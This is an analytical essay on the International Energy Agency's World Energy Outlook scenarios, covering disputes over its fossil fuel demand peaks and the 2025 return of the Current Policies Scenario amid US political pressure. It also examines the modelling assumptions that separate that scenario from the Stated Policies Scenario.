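The International Energy Agency later raised its projection of gas use in 2030 by 3% in World Energy Outlook 2024 and by another 7% in the 2025 edition, about 10% in all, and moved the gas peak to 2035. It also raised projected coal use in 2030 by about 6% in each edition. The change of government in Washington can explain some of the 2025 revision, but not the 2024 one.

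The case against the oil projection is weaker, although oil attracted more attention. The Senate staff cite the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expected demand to rise from 103 mb/d in 2024 to 108 mb/d in the early 2030s, 6 mb/d above the STEPS peak of 102 mb/d. Around half of that gap was already present in the 2024 figures, since the WEO put demand that year at about 100 mb/d, probably because the two count different liquids. The forecasts also differ on growth, about 5 mb/d against 2 mb/d, and slower sales of electric cars could account for a good part of that difference. Goldman Sachs, which the staff also cite, expected oil demand to peak too, but later (by 2034) and at a higher level (110 mb/d).

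The same evidence counts against the CPS, the scenario the staff wanted back. Its last two versions, from 2018 and 2019, put oil demand in 2030 at 110.5 to 111.5 mb/d. The staff call this "well within the range" of the private forecasts, but it is higher than any 2030 figure they quote from Goldman Sachs, Wood Mackenzie or the research firm Enverus.

Scenarios can also be wrong because governments weaken existing laws, not only because they fail to keep promises. Evans pointed out in 2022 that STEPS included the Inflation Reduction Act but not the more ambitious US target of halving emissions by 2030. The act was already law, so the CPS would have counted it too, and both scenarios would be wrong if a later government weakened it. Some evidence also supports counting plans before they become law. ACCR found that coal use and renewable energy in the 2024 version of STEPS closely matched the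 2021 version of the APS, which suggests that governments had turned a good number of their pledges into policy.

The National Center for Energy Analytics notes that the world used record amounts of oil, gas and coal in 2025. This counts against earlier claims that the fossil fuel era was over, but it doesn't refute the projection, since demand that peaks in 2029 can set a record every year until then.

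### Whether the WEO still had a neutral baseline

The IEA's own statements support the critics on this point. In WEO-2020, the first edition without the CPS, the agency warned readers against using STEPS "as a baseline or reference case". In early 2024, Laura Cozzi, one of the WEO's two lead authors, said that "STEPS for us is the baseline". The lawmakers asked Birol which statement was the agency's position. They also wrongly wrote that he had never publicly explained why the agency removed the CPS.

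The Senate staff give a good technical reason for wanting a baseline limited to existing law. Analysts measure what a policy does by comparing two projections:

effect of a policy = emissions without it − emissions with it.

If the baseline already includes the policy, the two terms are equal, so the policy's measured effect and cost are both zero. The staff say this happened in the United States when the Environmental Protection Agency assessed the Clean Power Plan, its 2015 rule on power station emissions. According to an industry analysis they cite, the agency had moved much of the plan's cost into its base case, which made the plan look cheap.

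Birol is right that the CPS was not neutral, but that doesn't answer this objection. Leaving out a policy that a government is about to adopt is an assumption, and the staff are wrong to suggest otherwise. However, a baseline for measuring policy needs a rule that outsiders can check, and it doesn't have to be neutral. Outsiders can more easily check whether a law is in force than whether the IEA was right to expect a government to carry out a plan.

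The staff also wanted the baseline to be realistic, which is a different requirement. They quote WEO-2000, in which the agency said that governments would "inevitably" adopt major new policies that its Reference Scenario left out. The old baseline was useful for comparison because nobody had to believe in it. Treating the CPS as the likely future is the same mistake as treating STEPS that way.

The absence of the CPS did the most harm when the IEA presented the peaks as a robust finding. In *A view with a peak*, the agency stressed that demand for each fossil fuel peaked before 2030 in all three WEO-2023 scenarios. This agreement was less reassuring than it seemed because all three scenarios included policies that governments had not yet adopted, and the NZE's goal required fossil fuel use to fall. When the IEA brought back the CPS in 2025, oil demand in that scenario was still rising in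 2050.

The staff blame environmental groups for the removal of the CPS. They cite the KR Foundation, a Danish funder that gave about $4.1 million between 2020 and 2022 to a project whose aims included aligning the IEA with the Paris Agreement. But the foundation's own account of its success is about the net zero scenario, not the CPS.

### Whether the projections discouraged investment

The Republicans Barrasso and McMorris Rodgers argued that low projections led companies to build too little supply. The campaign group Oil Change International had made the opposite argument in 2018, saying that high projections encouraged companies to build too much. Either claim could be true, but a drop in investment is not enough to show it.

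The timing doesn't fit well, because investment had already fallen before the first edition with a peak for each fuel. The National Center for Energy Analytics itself writes that spending on oil and gas exploration and development fell by 30% a decade ago and has stayed close to that level since. The IEA estimated that investment in oil and gas supply fell by a third in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand and prices. By 2022, according to the agency, US shale companies were putting financial discipline ahead of growth, and only some Middle Eastern producers were investing more than before the pandemic.

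The first peak projections also came with a call for more spending. In the 2022 version of STEPS, companies invest almost $650 billion a year in oil and gas production until 2030, over 50% more than in the years before. Only in October 2023 did the agency say that the scenario no longer required an increase. Any discouraging effect of STEPS itself should therefore show up mainly after that date. (The NZE could have had an effect earlier.)

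Investment in LNG, the fuel on which the IEA had become an outlier, grew during this period, evidently despite the agency's advice. In WEO-2023 the IEA counted 250 billion cubic metres of new yearly export capacity that companies had approved or begun building, and it warned of a glut. A year later it counted around 270 billion. According to the Institute for Energy Research, by late 2025 companies expected to open about 300 billion by 2030.

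There is better evidence of an effect on governments and banks. One example is the LNG pause, which the government has since reversed. Citing an IEA gas report, the Senate staff note that no US LNG project received a final investment decision in the months after the pause began. In *Senate Report*, Smith quotes a passage that says, citing the Financial Times, that BNP Paribas and Barclays referred to IEA forecasts when they stopped financing new oil and gas fields. The passage doesn't identify the scenario. HSBC's similar rule followed the NZE, so the banks may have been responding to that scenario instead of the peaks in STEPS. They may also have wanted a respectable source for a decision they had already made, and the fields they decline to finance can often find other lenders.

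To show that the projections reduced investment overall, someone would have to compare companies or lenders that relied on the IEA with similar ones that did not. The Senate staff make no such comparison in their chapter on the consequences of bias. Besides the LNG pause, they cite a newspaper article about rising investment in offshore oil and gas. They also list about ten other forecasters with higher projections, any of which an oil company or bank could have used.

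The staff feared a shortage and quoted J.P. Morgan's forecast that the oil market would be short by 1.1 mb/d in 2025 and by 7.1 mb/d in 2030. The IEA's monthly figures imply a surplus of about 1 mb/d in 2025. Supply fell sharply in 2026, but the cause was the war in the Gulf. The forecast for 2030 is still untested, and because new fields take years to develop, the effects of too little investment in 2023 or 2024 might not appear until then.

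## How the Current Policies Scenario came back in 2025

In December 2024 Senator Barrasso's staff asked the IEA to restore a "business as usual" case. By the end of March 2025 the agency had announced that the Current Policies Scenario (CPS) would return, but few people noticed. It made the announcement in a calendar notice about the next World Energy Outlook, according to Axios' *Key energy agency goes back to the future* (2025). The best-known American threats against the agency came later, in June and July, which complicates the popular story that the IEA gave in to them.

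### The pressure campaign

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and in February he ordered the State Department to review American membership of international organizations within six months and recommend which to leave. In March, Energy Department officials pressed the State Department to help them push out Mary Warlick, a retired American diplomat and the IEA's second-in-command. The State Department protected her that time. Dabbs and Schonhardt (2025), in *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official*, attribute this to one anonymous former State Department official and don't say whether it happened before or after the calendar notice.

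On 24 June, Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former head of an oilfield services company, told the news site Breitbart that the IEA's projection of a peak in oil demand this decade was "nonsensical", because consumption had risen for decades and seven billion people wanted the living standards of the richest billion. The desire for higher living standards is a good reason to expect more demand for energy, but not necessarily for oil. The week before, the IEA had argued that electric cars and substitutes for oil in power stations were already slowing the growth in oil use. In a statement quoted in Axios' *DOE secretary joins criticism of energy agency's oil forecast* (2025), the agency did not dispute Wright's criticism, but said it welcomed feedback and attached "great importance" to its dialogue with his department.

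On 15 July, at an energy summit in Pittsburgh, Wright first threatened to pull the United States out of the IEA. He told Bloomberg that the country would either "reform the way the IEA operates" or withdraw, and that he strongly preferred reform. He also said he had been talking to Birol, according to Rigzone's *USA Threatens to Abandon IEA Over Green Leaning Energy Forecasts*.

A week later, on 23 July, the House Appropriations Committee approved a State Department spending bill by 35 votes to 27, on party lines, according to USGLC's *International Affairs Budget Update* (2025). In a report attached to the bill, House Republicans called for an end to American funding of the IEA, which IENE's *House Republicans Move to Pull Funding for International Energy Agency* (2025) puts at about $6 million a year. They accused the agency of having "abandoned objectivity" in its information on energy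 supply, according to Dabbs's *House appropriators look to cancel funding for IEA* (2025), which was a broader charge than a complaint about scenarios. Both chambers of Congress would have had to approve the cut.

On 7 August (July, according to Carbon Brief), Dabbs and Schonhardt described a "ratcheted-up" pressure campaign. The administration again wanted to replace Warlick, and in recent IEA meetings American officials had urged the agency to stop publishing data that they thought promoted clean power. A Republican lobbyist close to the Energy Department said officials wanted to place "operatives" in the agency who could change it from inside. Jonathan Elkind, who worked on international energy policy in the Obama administration, told the reporters that the United States was entitled to argue for a different agenda but not to insist that everybody else change.

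In the same article, an IEA spokesperson confirmed that the next WEO would include the CPS. The agency had announced this before Wright said anything in public, although a reader in August could easily have taken it for a concession to him.

*The Myth of Peak Fossil-Fuel Demand Is Crumbling* (Blas, 2025), the column that drew most attention to the change, came out on 11 September. Blas described a draft of the WEO that half a dozen people had read, in which oil and gas use rises until 2050 under current policies, and wrote that the CPS was returning "in part" because of pressure from the Trump administration. The IEA declined to comment. It explained the change in a commentary in early November and published the report on 12 November, during the opening days of the COP30 climate summit in Brazil.

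### The agency's reasons in 2020 and 2025

When the IEA dropped the CPS in 2020, it said it was "difficult to imagine" business as usual prevailing given the pandemic. In a November 2025 commentary, the agency said it had discontinued the scenario "amid turmoil in energy markets" and rapid changes in policy. It saw "merit in revisiting" the scenario now that the world had come through the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed.

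The agency gave different but compatible reasons for dropping the CPS. In 2020 it judged the scenario itself to be implausible. Five years later it described the omission as a response to unusual times, which made the scenario's return sound almost automatic. The agency had also called the CPS a "business as-usual" approach when dropping it, but in 2025 it warned that the phrase "can be misleading".

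The later explanation does not account for why the CPS returned in 2025 rather than in 2024. The pandemic emergency was over well before WEO-2024, and the worst of the energy crisis had passed too, yet that edition had no CPS. When Republicans asked about the omission in 2024, Birol replied that the CPS had never been neutral. That argument had nothing to do with the pandemic and was just as true in 2025.

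In an interview that BusinessDay carried when the report came out, Birol instead said the main reason for the new scenarios was "growing uncertainties" in politics, the economy and energy, and he rejected the suggestion that American pressure was behind the CPS. The agency also told the Financial Times it had discussed its approach with all its member governments, which had "expressed their interest in multiple scenarios", according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025).

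Greater uncertainty is a better argument for bringing the scenario back than the end of the pandemic, because uncertainty is a reason to publish a wider range of futures. But the agency added one scenario and removed another.

### The missing pledges scenario

The IEA brought back the CPS in WEO-2025 but dropped the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS). It said many countries had not yet submitted their new pledges, mostly for 2035, so an updated APS would have given "only a partial picture".

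By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties to the Paris Agreement, which together produce 63% of greenhouse gas emissions, had submitted targets for 2035, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. But the agency could still have run the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS) on the pledges it had. The APS had never required a new target from every country. The 2024 version included all major announcements up to the end of August, according to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025), and many of those older targets, including pledges to reach net zero by mid-century, still stood.

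Replacing the APS with the CPS narrowed the range of oil demand across the exploratory scenarios and moved it upward. In the 2024 edition, by Blas's account, oil demand in 2050 was 93 mb/d in the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) and 54 in the APS. In the 2025 edition, it was about 97 in STEPS and 113 in the CPS. The gap between the two scenarios therefore shrank from 39 mb/d to about 16, and both 2025 figures were higher than either 2024 figure. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE) still covered the low end, but as a route to a goal, so readers could no longer see what governments' promises would add up to.

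The IEA promised to assess the new pledges once it had a more complete picture, and it published an assessment in 2026. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* reports that more than 130 countries had submitted NDCs (the official term for countries' climate pledges) by 27 March of that year, covering close to 75% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. But Evans reports that the main scenarios in WEO-2026 were again the CPS, STEPS and NZE, without the APS, although most of the missing pledges had arrived by then.

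A pledges scenario would still have shown readers a clearly different future, because the APS counted long-term pledges as well as 2035 targets. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from an independent group that rates governments' climate action, projects warming of 2.7 °C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. If they also meet their binding long-term targets, the figure falls to 2.1 °C. One possible defence of leaving out a pledges scenario is that the new pledges add little to existing policy, and the agency said much the same about the 2035 targets in WEO-2025, but this is true only of the 2035 targets.

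Little connects this omission with Washington. The Senate staff's main demands were about the CPS, investment and access to data, and Wright publicly complained about the peak in oil demand in STEPS.

### Why the scenario returned

The main alternative explanation to American pressure is that governments had retreated from climate policy, which made a future with no new policies worth considering again. The agency announced the CPS in March 2025, so whatever caused the decision must have happened by then.

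| | By March 2025 | After March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | The Republicans' letter and the Senate staff's report in 2024, Trump's election, his review of memberships | Wright's criticism and threat, the House committee's vote |
| Retreat from climate policy | The start of the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement | US cuts in support for clean energy, weaker EU targets |

Wright's threat therefore cannot have caused the decision to restore the CPS. The Institute for Energy Research, which welcomed the change, credits Wright with having "forced" the agency to return to its original mission. *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* (Beer, 2025), which quotes mainly climate campaigners, also places the turning point in the summer. Both accounts omit the March notice.

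Pressure could still have been the cause, because it began long before Wright. Republicans in Congress had asked for the CPS in March 2024 and again that December, and House Republicans had hinted that American funding might depend on Birol's cooperation. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress that November. Birol had defended the omission in April 2024, and less than a year later his agency reversed it. If the agency expected trouble from the new administration, it might well have granted the easiest of its critics' requests before anyone there had to repeat it.

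The timing does not show whether the IEA revived the scenario because of political pressure or because of a retreat from clean energy policies, since the same election led to both the pressure and much of the retreat. Trump's plans for energy policy were clear from January, although Congress did not cut clean energy subsidies until July.

The retreat was real but small worldwide. Birol told the Financial Times that climate change was "declining rapidly" on the international policy agenda. Dourian reports in *IEA Outlook Revives Oil Demand Growth Debate Amid Rising Energy Security Risks* that the agency projected 30% less renewable capacity in the United States in 2035 than it had a year earlier. Yet projected warming in STEPS, which includes both weaker and stronger plans, rose only from 2.4 °C to 2.5 °C. Evans noted that the agency also counted major new policies in 48 countries, some of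 which, including Brazil's and Japan's, favoured cleaner energy.

Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies rose by a similarly small amount, from 2.6 °C to 2.7 °C, after five years in which government action overall had "essentially stalled". If the stall began around 2021, it would have been just as good a reason to restore the CPS in 2022 or 2023.

The agency's history also suggests that the American retreat from climate policy was not enough by itself to bring the CPS back. The agency dropped the scenario in October 2020, during Trump's first term and a month before the United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the first time. By 2025, Republicans had also spent a year demanding that the agency restore it.

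The retreat explanation is strongest as an argument about uncertainty. American plans that the IEA had counted as likely in 2024 disappeared within months of the election. A careful modeller might then reasonably ask what would happen if stated plans failed elsewhere too, even without changing the central estimate much. The energy industry had similar doubts. In September 2025 BP postponed its projected peak in oil consumption, which it had expected as early as that year. However, BP did this by changing its numbers, and the IEA could likewise have responded to the retreat by changing STEPS alone.

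The agency may also have come to agree with its critics. The Senate staff had a good argument for measuring new policies against a baseline of existing law. But if that argument persuaded the IEA, one would expect the agency to have used it in the November commentary, which doesn't mention measuring policy.

The statements of the people involved are limited evidence of whether the IEA acted under pressure. The IEA denied it, but had to do so if it wanted to keep its reputation for independence. The agency also said it had consulted all its members, but this is consistent with pressure too, since the United States is one of them. The IEA, the Energy Department and Barrasso did not answer when a reporter asked about American influence for Inside Climate News' *International Energy Report Projects a Slower Transition to Renewables*. The IEA's silence means little, because it denied the charge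 to other journalists at about the same time.

Evans, Blas and Dourian all attribute the return at least partly to Washington. They know the agency well, but none of them cites a document or an official describing how it made the decision. Blas's sources showed him the draft, but he doesn't say whether they also told him why it included the scenario. He also writes that the agency dropped the CPS in 2020 partly because of pressure from European governments and green campaigners. If that is right, politics shaped both decisions, but he gives no evidence of the 2020 pressure, and the campaigners' published demands had barely mentioned the scenario.

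Records from inside the agency could show which explanation is right. If several governments besides the American one had asked for the CPS before March 2025, its return would look like a response to changing policy or to general demand. If the modellers had begun planning it before the November 2024 election, the new administration could not have been the cause, although Congress still could. The agency's later decisions would also be evidence if one cause disappeared and the other remained, for example if the American government lost interest in the CPS while climate policy stayed weak. WEO-2026 kept the CPS, but both causes were still present.

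American pressure was probably the main reason the scenario came back in 2025. The demand was specific and came from people who could cut the agency's funding. The agency had rejected it the year before, but met it soon after they took power. The retreat from climate policy made the decision easier to defend.

Wright's threats may have affected what the agency did after March, such as putting the CPS ahead of STEPS, but there is no direct evidence of this. The few leaked numbers are not evidence that he influenced the modelling. Between the September draft and the published report, oil demand in 2050 under the CPS fell from 114 to 113 mb/d, and the peak in coal use moved from the 2030s to before 2030. Both changes were the opposite of what he would have wanted.

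### Reactions

Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) raised the question, on publication day, of whether the report would reduce American criticism. Any reduction was short-lived, as Wright said in February 2026 that he was "definitely not satisfied", according to Bloomberg's *US Renews Threat to Withdraw From IEA Over Climate Advocacy* (2026). If the agency hoped the CPS would satisfy the US government, it misjudged what the government wanted. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a critic of the earlier oil scenarios, was more positive, calling the edition a "significant yet incomplete return to analytical realism".

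OPEC claimed vindication. It recalled that the IEA had announced two years earlier that the fossil fuel era was coming to an end, and said the agency's assertions had now had a "rendezvous with reality", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPEC*. OPEC's criticism of the agency's confident language in 2023 was fair, but it was not a fair reading of the new report. Oil demand still peaked around 2030 in STEPS, and the agency did not say which scenario was more likely. Blas had predicted in September that the fossil fuel industry would use the CPS in this way.

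Some news reports made a similar mistake. Inspectioneering's *IEA world oil and gas demand could grow until 2050* (2025) described the new scenario as a departure from the agency's earlier expectations. Dourian objected that people were comparing two different scenarios. The proper comparison was with the last CPS, from 2019, which had higher oil demand.

Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, told Beer that Trump had pressured the IEA to "resurrect a zombie scenario from the past". He objected that clean energy's momentum "evaporates" in it, which he thought unrealistic given the progress of renewables. David Tong of Oil Change International said there was "poison on the menu", but he also said the peaks in STEPS confirmed that no single country could stop the energy transition. Christophe Etienne of the campaign group Reclaim Finance accused the agency of no longer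 providing a credible scenario for staying close to 1.5 °C. The report still included the NZE, so this complaint is better understood as being about how far warming overshoots 1.5 °C in the newer version.

Greg Muttitt, who had argued in 2018 that the agency's choice of central scenario influenced investment, made a narrower criticism. He called the edition "good analysis, but terrible comms". He argued that readers would take the CPS for business as usual, whatever the agency told them, because of its name and because it came first. He thought STEPS was the better guide to where existing policies were leading. The name is more accurate than he allows, since the CPS does count only policies in force. But its modellers also assumed that new technology would spread slowly, which readers can't tell from the name.

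His concern about the order was reasonable, but the order wasn't the only sign of each scenario's importance. Carbon Brief found that the agency mentioned STEPS slightly more often than the CPS, and the agency described STEPS as reflecting the "prevailing direction of travel".

Some people who disliked the origin of the CPS still found it useful. The climate investor group Follow This said that the IEA had given in to American pressure, but the group's *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025) called the scenario "a wake-up call" because it leads to 2.9 °C of warming. Blas also saw the prospect of more pollution as a reason to act. Dourian thought it unlikely that governments would leave their policies unchanged, but found the scenario's caution somewhat realistic because the United States and the European Union had both weakened climate policies.

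Journalists now had to choose for themselves which scenario to treat as the default. The Irish Times ran the Financial Times report under the headline "Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change of course". On the same day, Carbon Brief reported in its headline that fossil fuel use would peak before 2030 "unless 'stated policies' are abandoned". Both headlines included a condition, but the Irish Times presented the CPS as the world's present course, while Carbon Brief presented STEPS that way.

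## What the reinstated scenario assumes

For the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), the IEA's modellers started from the laws in force, but they also had to make assumptions that its name doesn't suggest: what happens when a law runs out, how fast people take up new technology and how long sanctions on oil exporters last. They made different choices on the first two points for the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), so the gap between the scenarios reflects those choices as well as the effect of governments' promises.

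### Which policies count

The CPS includes only laws in force, while STEPS adds plans the modellers judged likely. Where a policy aims for a range of outcomes, the CPS uses the lower end. The plans in STEPS include official strategies, such as one for the mix of power stations in a given year. According to WEO-2025, the modellers judged such targets by considering whether the country had the markets, infrastructure and finance to meet them.

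Evans, writing for Carbon Brief, lists some of the plans that this rule excludes from the CPS, including the latest national electricity plans of Japan and South Korea, EU countries' pledges to phase out coal, and the emissions trading schemes that Brazil, Turkey and India intend to start. The rule also excludes a $1.1 billion EU auction to help industry cut emissions, because the EU had announced the auction but not yet earmarked the funds.

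Both scenarios include the American retreat from clean energy, because Congress made much of it law in 2025. Tax credits for electric cars end that September in both. If a government proposes to weaken a law, the modellers can count the proposal in STEPS, but in the CPS they keep the law as it stands. The laws they keep include strict existing EU standards, under which the vast majority of new cars in the EU are electric by 2035 even in the CPS.

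The IEA still had to make judgements when applying this narrow rule. ACCR's *Investor bulletin IEA 2025 World Energy Outlook* lists China's extension of its carbon market to cement, steel and aluminium among the policies missing from the CPS. Yet in WEO-2025 the IEA says this extension accounts for most of the recent rise in the share of world emissions covered by carbon prices. The CPS also includes a fall of 1 mb/d in Middle Eastern oil use for electricity, which the IEA attributes mainly to "current policy plans in Saudi Arabia". That may be loose wording for a policy already under way, but a strict reading of the rule would exclude plans.

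The oil supply assumptions in the CPS depart further from current policy. Sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela are in force, but the modellers assumed that they would gradually ease. Output from the three countries stays level until 2035 and then rises by 4 mb/d, to 20 mb/d in 2050. OPEC and its allies produce 8 mb/d more in 2050 than they ever have. The IEA acknowledges that if the sanctions last, other producers would have to invest more and prices would probably be higher. Higher prices would reduce demand somewhat, so the level of oil use in the CPS depends partly on governments easing sanctions.

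### What happens when a policy expires

Many policies have a target for a particular year but none for later years. The IEA's example is the fuel efficiency of new Japanese cars.

| Litres per 100 km, new cars in Japan | 2016 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | 5 | About 4 | About 4 |
| STEPS | 5 | About 4 | About 3 |

Until 2030 the two scenarios are identical. Japan's standards bring fuel use down from 5 litres to 4, or by about 1.6% a year. After that, the modellers hold it at 4 litres in the CPS, while in STEPS they assume that Japan goes on tightening the standard in line with its previous ambition. If fuel use kept falling by 1.6% a year, it would reach

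4 × (1 − 0.016)²⁰ ≈ 2.9 litres

in 2050, close to the IEA's figure. Someone who drove a new car 10,000 km that year would use about 400 litres of fuel in the CPS and 300 in STEPS.

The modellers counted the same standard in both scenarios. This difference comes from their different guesses about what would follow it, neither of which is neutral.

The IEA's descriptions of the expiry rule don't quite match. Its pre-publication commentary said that time-bound policies in the CPS continue after their end date without getting stricter. The report says that support for renewable power "is not extended after stipulated end-dates". The two statements are compatible if efficiency standards stay at their last level and subsidies stop. But someone who read only the commentary could easily expect the subsidies to continue, which would make the scenario much greener.

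The expiry rule can also become an assumption about technology. The efficiency of new air conditioners has improved by more than 3% a year since 2015. In the CPS it stops improving, because governments do not tighten their minimum standards. Yet the IEA reports that shops in every market already stock models much more efficient than the average one people buy, at little or no extra cost. The CPS therefore also assumes that manufacturers and buyers will make no further progress unless standards require it.

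### Slower uptake of new technology

New technology also spreads more slowly in the CPS. This is the second main difference between the scenarios, and it is not apparent from either scenario's name. According to the IEA, earlier editions of the two scenarios differed in the same way, before the agency brought the CPS back.

This can matter a lot for electric cars. They made up about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, and the IEA expected more than a quarter in 2025. In the CPS, their share reaches about 40% in 2035 and then stalls, with most of the increase coming from China and Europe. Elsewhere, the share stays close to its current level until 2050. Evans points out that this includes India and the United States, where the share is low.

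Policy is an obvious explanation for the American case, since Congress ended the tax credits. It is a weaker explanation for India's, because the Indian government recently launched an incentive scheme for electric vehicles. Battery packs became 20% cheaper in 2024, and two-thirds of the electric cars on sale in China already cost less than comparable petrol models. For India's share to stay flat for 25 years, cheap electric cars would have to remain unavailable or unattractive there. The IEA points to limited charging infrastructure and weak policy support in such countries. These are real obstacles, but a developing country can overcome them quickly, as Viet Nam's electric share had already passed 40% by 2025.

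The agency itself soon became more optimistic. In its 2026 exploratory scenarios, electric cars make up around 50% of car sales in 2035 without any new policy announcements. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) has the electric fleet in the CPS growing more than fivefold by 2035, to over 450 million vehicles (excluding two- and three-wheelers), but with little growth in regions with limited policy support.

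Other assumptions in the CPS have even less to do with legislation. Aircraft became about 2.5% more fuel-efficient each year over the past decade, but in the CPS the rate falls to 0.9% because, the IEA explains, companies introduce few new models. Solar and wind power are already competitive on cost in many regions, but in the CPS difficulties connecting them to the grid keep yearly solar additions flat until 2035.

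### What the two scenarios produce

The table gives the main results, for 2050 unless another year is stated. The coal figures are approximate because they are based on percentages from Evans and the IEA and on the IEA's 2024 figure. The National Center for Energy Analytics calculated the growth in total energy demand.

| | 2024 | CPS | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, mb/d | 100 | 113 | 97 |
| Natural gas, billion cubic metres | About 4,300 | 5,600 | About 4,650 |
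| Coal, million tonnes of coal equivalent | 6,090 | About 4,800 | About 3,300 |
| Total energy demand, change from 2024 | – | +32% | +19% |
| Energy-related carbon dioxide, billion tonnes a year | 38 | About 39 | Below 30 |
| Oil price, in 2024 dollars a barrel | 79 | 106 | 76 |
| Warming in 2100 | – | 2.9 °C | 2.5 °C |

News reports differ on how much oil use grows in the CPS. Evans gives 11% by 2050, while Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030* gives about 13%. Measured in barrels, the increase is 13%, from the 100 mb/d reported in Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) to 113 mb/d. Rounding can't explain the lower figure, since even an increase from 100.5 to 112.5 mb/d would be almost 12%. Evans was probably comparing the energy in the oil instead of its volume. Much of the growth is in feedstock for plastics and chemicals, which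 includes ethane and liquefied petroleum gas. A barrel of these contains less energy than a barrel of crude, so total energy grows more slowly than the number of barrels.

People get broadly the same amount of heating, cooling and transport in both scenarios, but this takes more energy in the CPS because their equipment is less efficient and because engines and power stations lose more energy as waste heat. Chris Wright argues that billions of people want higher living standards, but this can't explain the gap between the scenarios, because the poor do not live better in the CPS, even though it uses more oil. Developing countries in Asia also pay about 25% more for imported fossil fuels in 2035 in the CPS.

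In the CPS, coal use starts to fall before 2030 and ends up about a fifth lower than today. Renewables nearly triple and become the world's largest source of energy before 2050. According to the IEA, temperatures in its scenarios diverge only after 2035. Warming passes 2 °C around 2050 in the CPS and around 2060 in STEPS.

### How much of the gap comes from policy

The two scenarios differ by 16 mb/d in projected oil demand in 2050. Separating the effect of the policies from that of the technology assumptions would require changing each while holding the other fixed. That takes four model runs, and the two scenarios provide only two.

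| Oil demand in 2050 | Slower technology | Faster technology |
|---|---|---|
| Only policies in force | CPS: 113 mb/d | No scenario |
| Planned policies too | No scenario | STEPS: 97 mb/d |

A single extra run would not show how much of the gap comes from policy and how much from technology, because the two affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster technology under existing laws cut demand to 105 mb/d. Technology would then seem to explain 8 mb/d of the gap and policy the other 8. But if planned policies with slower technology cut demand to 101 mb/d, policy would seem to explain 12 mb/d and technology only 4. Such a result is quite possible, since governments can pay for the grids and chargers whose absence slows technology down. In the IEA's model, costs also fall faster when people install more of a technology, so a policy that increases sales lowers later costs.

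In WEO-2025, the IEA does break down the gap in another way, dividing the difference in energy demand among fuel switching in power stations, electric transport, and weaker efficiency in transport, buildings and industry. It also attributes about 40% of the gap in oil demand in 2035, or 2 of the 5 mb/d, to slower sales of electric vehicles. This shows where the extra oil is used, but not whether sales are slower because a subsidy ended or because the modellers assumed there would be too few chargers. For renewable power, the agency cites both less policy support and greater difficulties with the grid, without saying how much each contributes.

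Before publication, the IEA promised to release its assumptions and detailed information about the model. A list of assumptions is useful, but it can't show how much each one contributed to the result. The published comparison therefore isn't enough to separate the effects of policy from those of technology, though it does suggest that technology has more than a minor effect. The IEA mostly blames the grid for solar additions no longer growing in places where solar power is already cheap.

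Oil also costs $30 a barrel more in the CPS than in STEPS in 2050, which encourages people to use less of it. At equal prices, the gap in oil demand would be wider than 16 mb/d.

### Whether the CPS is business as usual

The phrase "business as usual" can mean that governments adopt no new policies, or that existing trends continue. The CPS fits the first meaning fairly well, apart from the easing of sanctions. The dispute is mostly about whether it fits the second. In the CPS, the spread of some new technologies slows down. The IEA argues that these technologies are already spreading quickly because of their economics and established policies, so business as usual would mean that they keep spreading, in some cases faster.

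The growth rates partly support both sides.

| | Recent record | CPS to 2035 | STEPS to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy demand | +1.6% a year | +1.2% a year | +0.7% a year |
| Energy used by final consumers | +1.3% a year | +1.3% a year | +1.0% a year |
| Oil demand | +0.7 mb/d a year | +0.5 mb/d a year | Roughly flat |
| Solar additions | Growing fast, 540 GW in 2024 | About 540 GW a year | Higher than in the CPS |
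| Electric cars' share of sales | 20% in 2024, over 25% in 2025 | About 40% in 2035 | Over 50% in 2035 |

For total energy and oil, the CPS is closer to the record of the past decade than STEPS is. American critics who call the CPS business as usual are right about this, though neither the IEA nor Evans acknowledges it. But the CPS does not continue recent trends in technologies such as electric cars. The electric share of car sales rose by about five percentage points in 2025. In the CPS it rises by about fifteen points over the next ten years, and even in STEPS it rises only about half as fast as it did in 2025.

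The totals in the CPS stay near their old trend partly because two changes offset each other. Growth in China's energy demand falls from 3.6% a year to 1.1%, which alone would slow world demand growth considerably, but slower efficiency gains push it back up.

The National Center for Energy Analytics accepts the IEA's point that the CPS isn't strictly business as usual, on the grounds that the phrase implies no further changes in policy, which it considers unlikely. But the modellers assumed no further changes in the CPS, so the scenario would qualify by this definition. ACCR likewise attributes the IEA's warning to the narrow choice of policies, although the agency's stated reason was the slowdown in technology that the scenario assumes. Both organizations had studied the edition closely but overlooked this assumption, which the scenario's name doesn't mention.

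Evans goes further than the IEA and describes the CPS as a world in which governments abandon their plans and follow Donald Trump in dismantling climate policy. This is a fair description of the result for a proposal that never becomes law, because leaving a plan out of a model has the same effect on the numbers as assuming the government drops it. But the comparison with Trump exaggerates how much climate policy is lost in the scenario. His administration and Congress repealed support that was already law, whereas in the CPS every other country keeps the laws it has. If other governments did the same as the US, the EU might cancel its car standards, and emissions could well be higher than in the CPS.

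The National Center for Energy Analytics also calls the CPS a realistic baseline, a claim that matters mainly to readers who want a forecast. In the claim's favour, several governments have weakened support for electric cars, and the IEA has lowered its own projections of electric car sales in advanced economies. The CPS's gas projections are also close to the reference projections of the US Energy Information Administration, OPEC and the Institute of Energy Economics in Japan.

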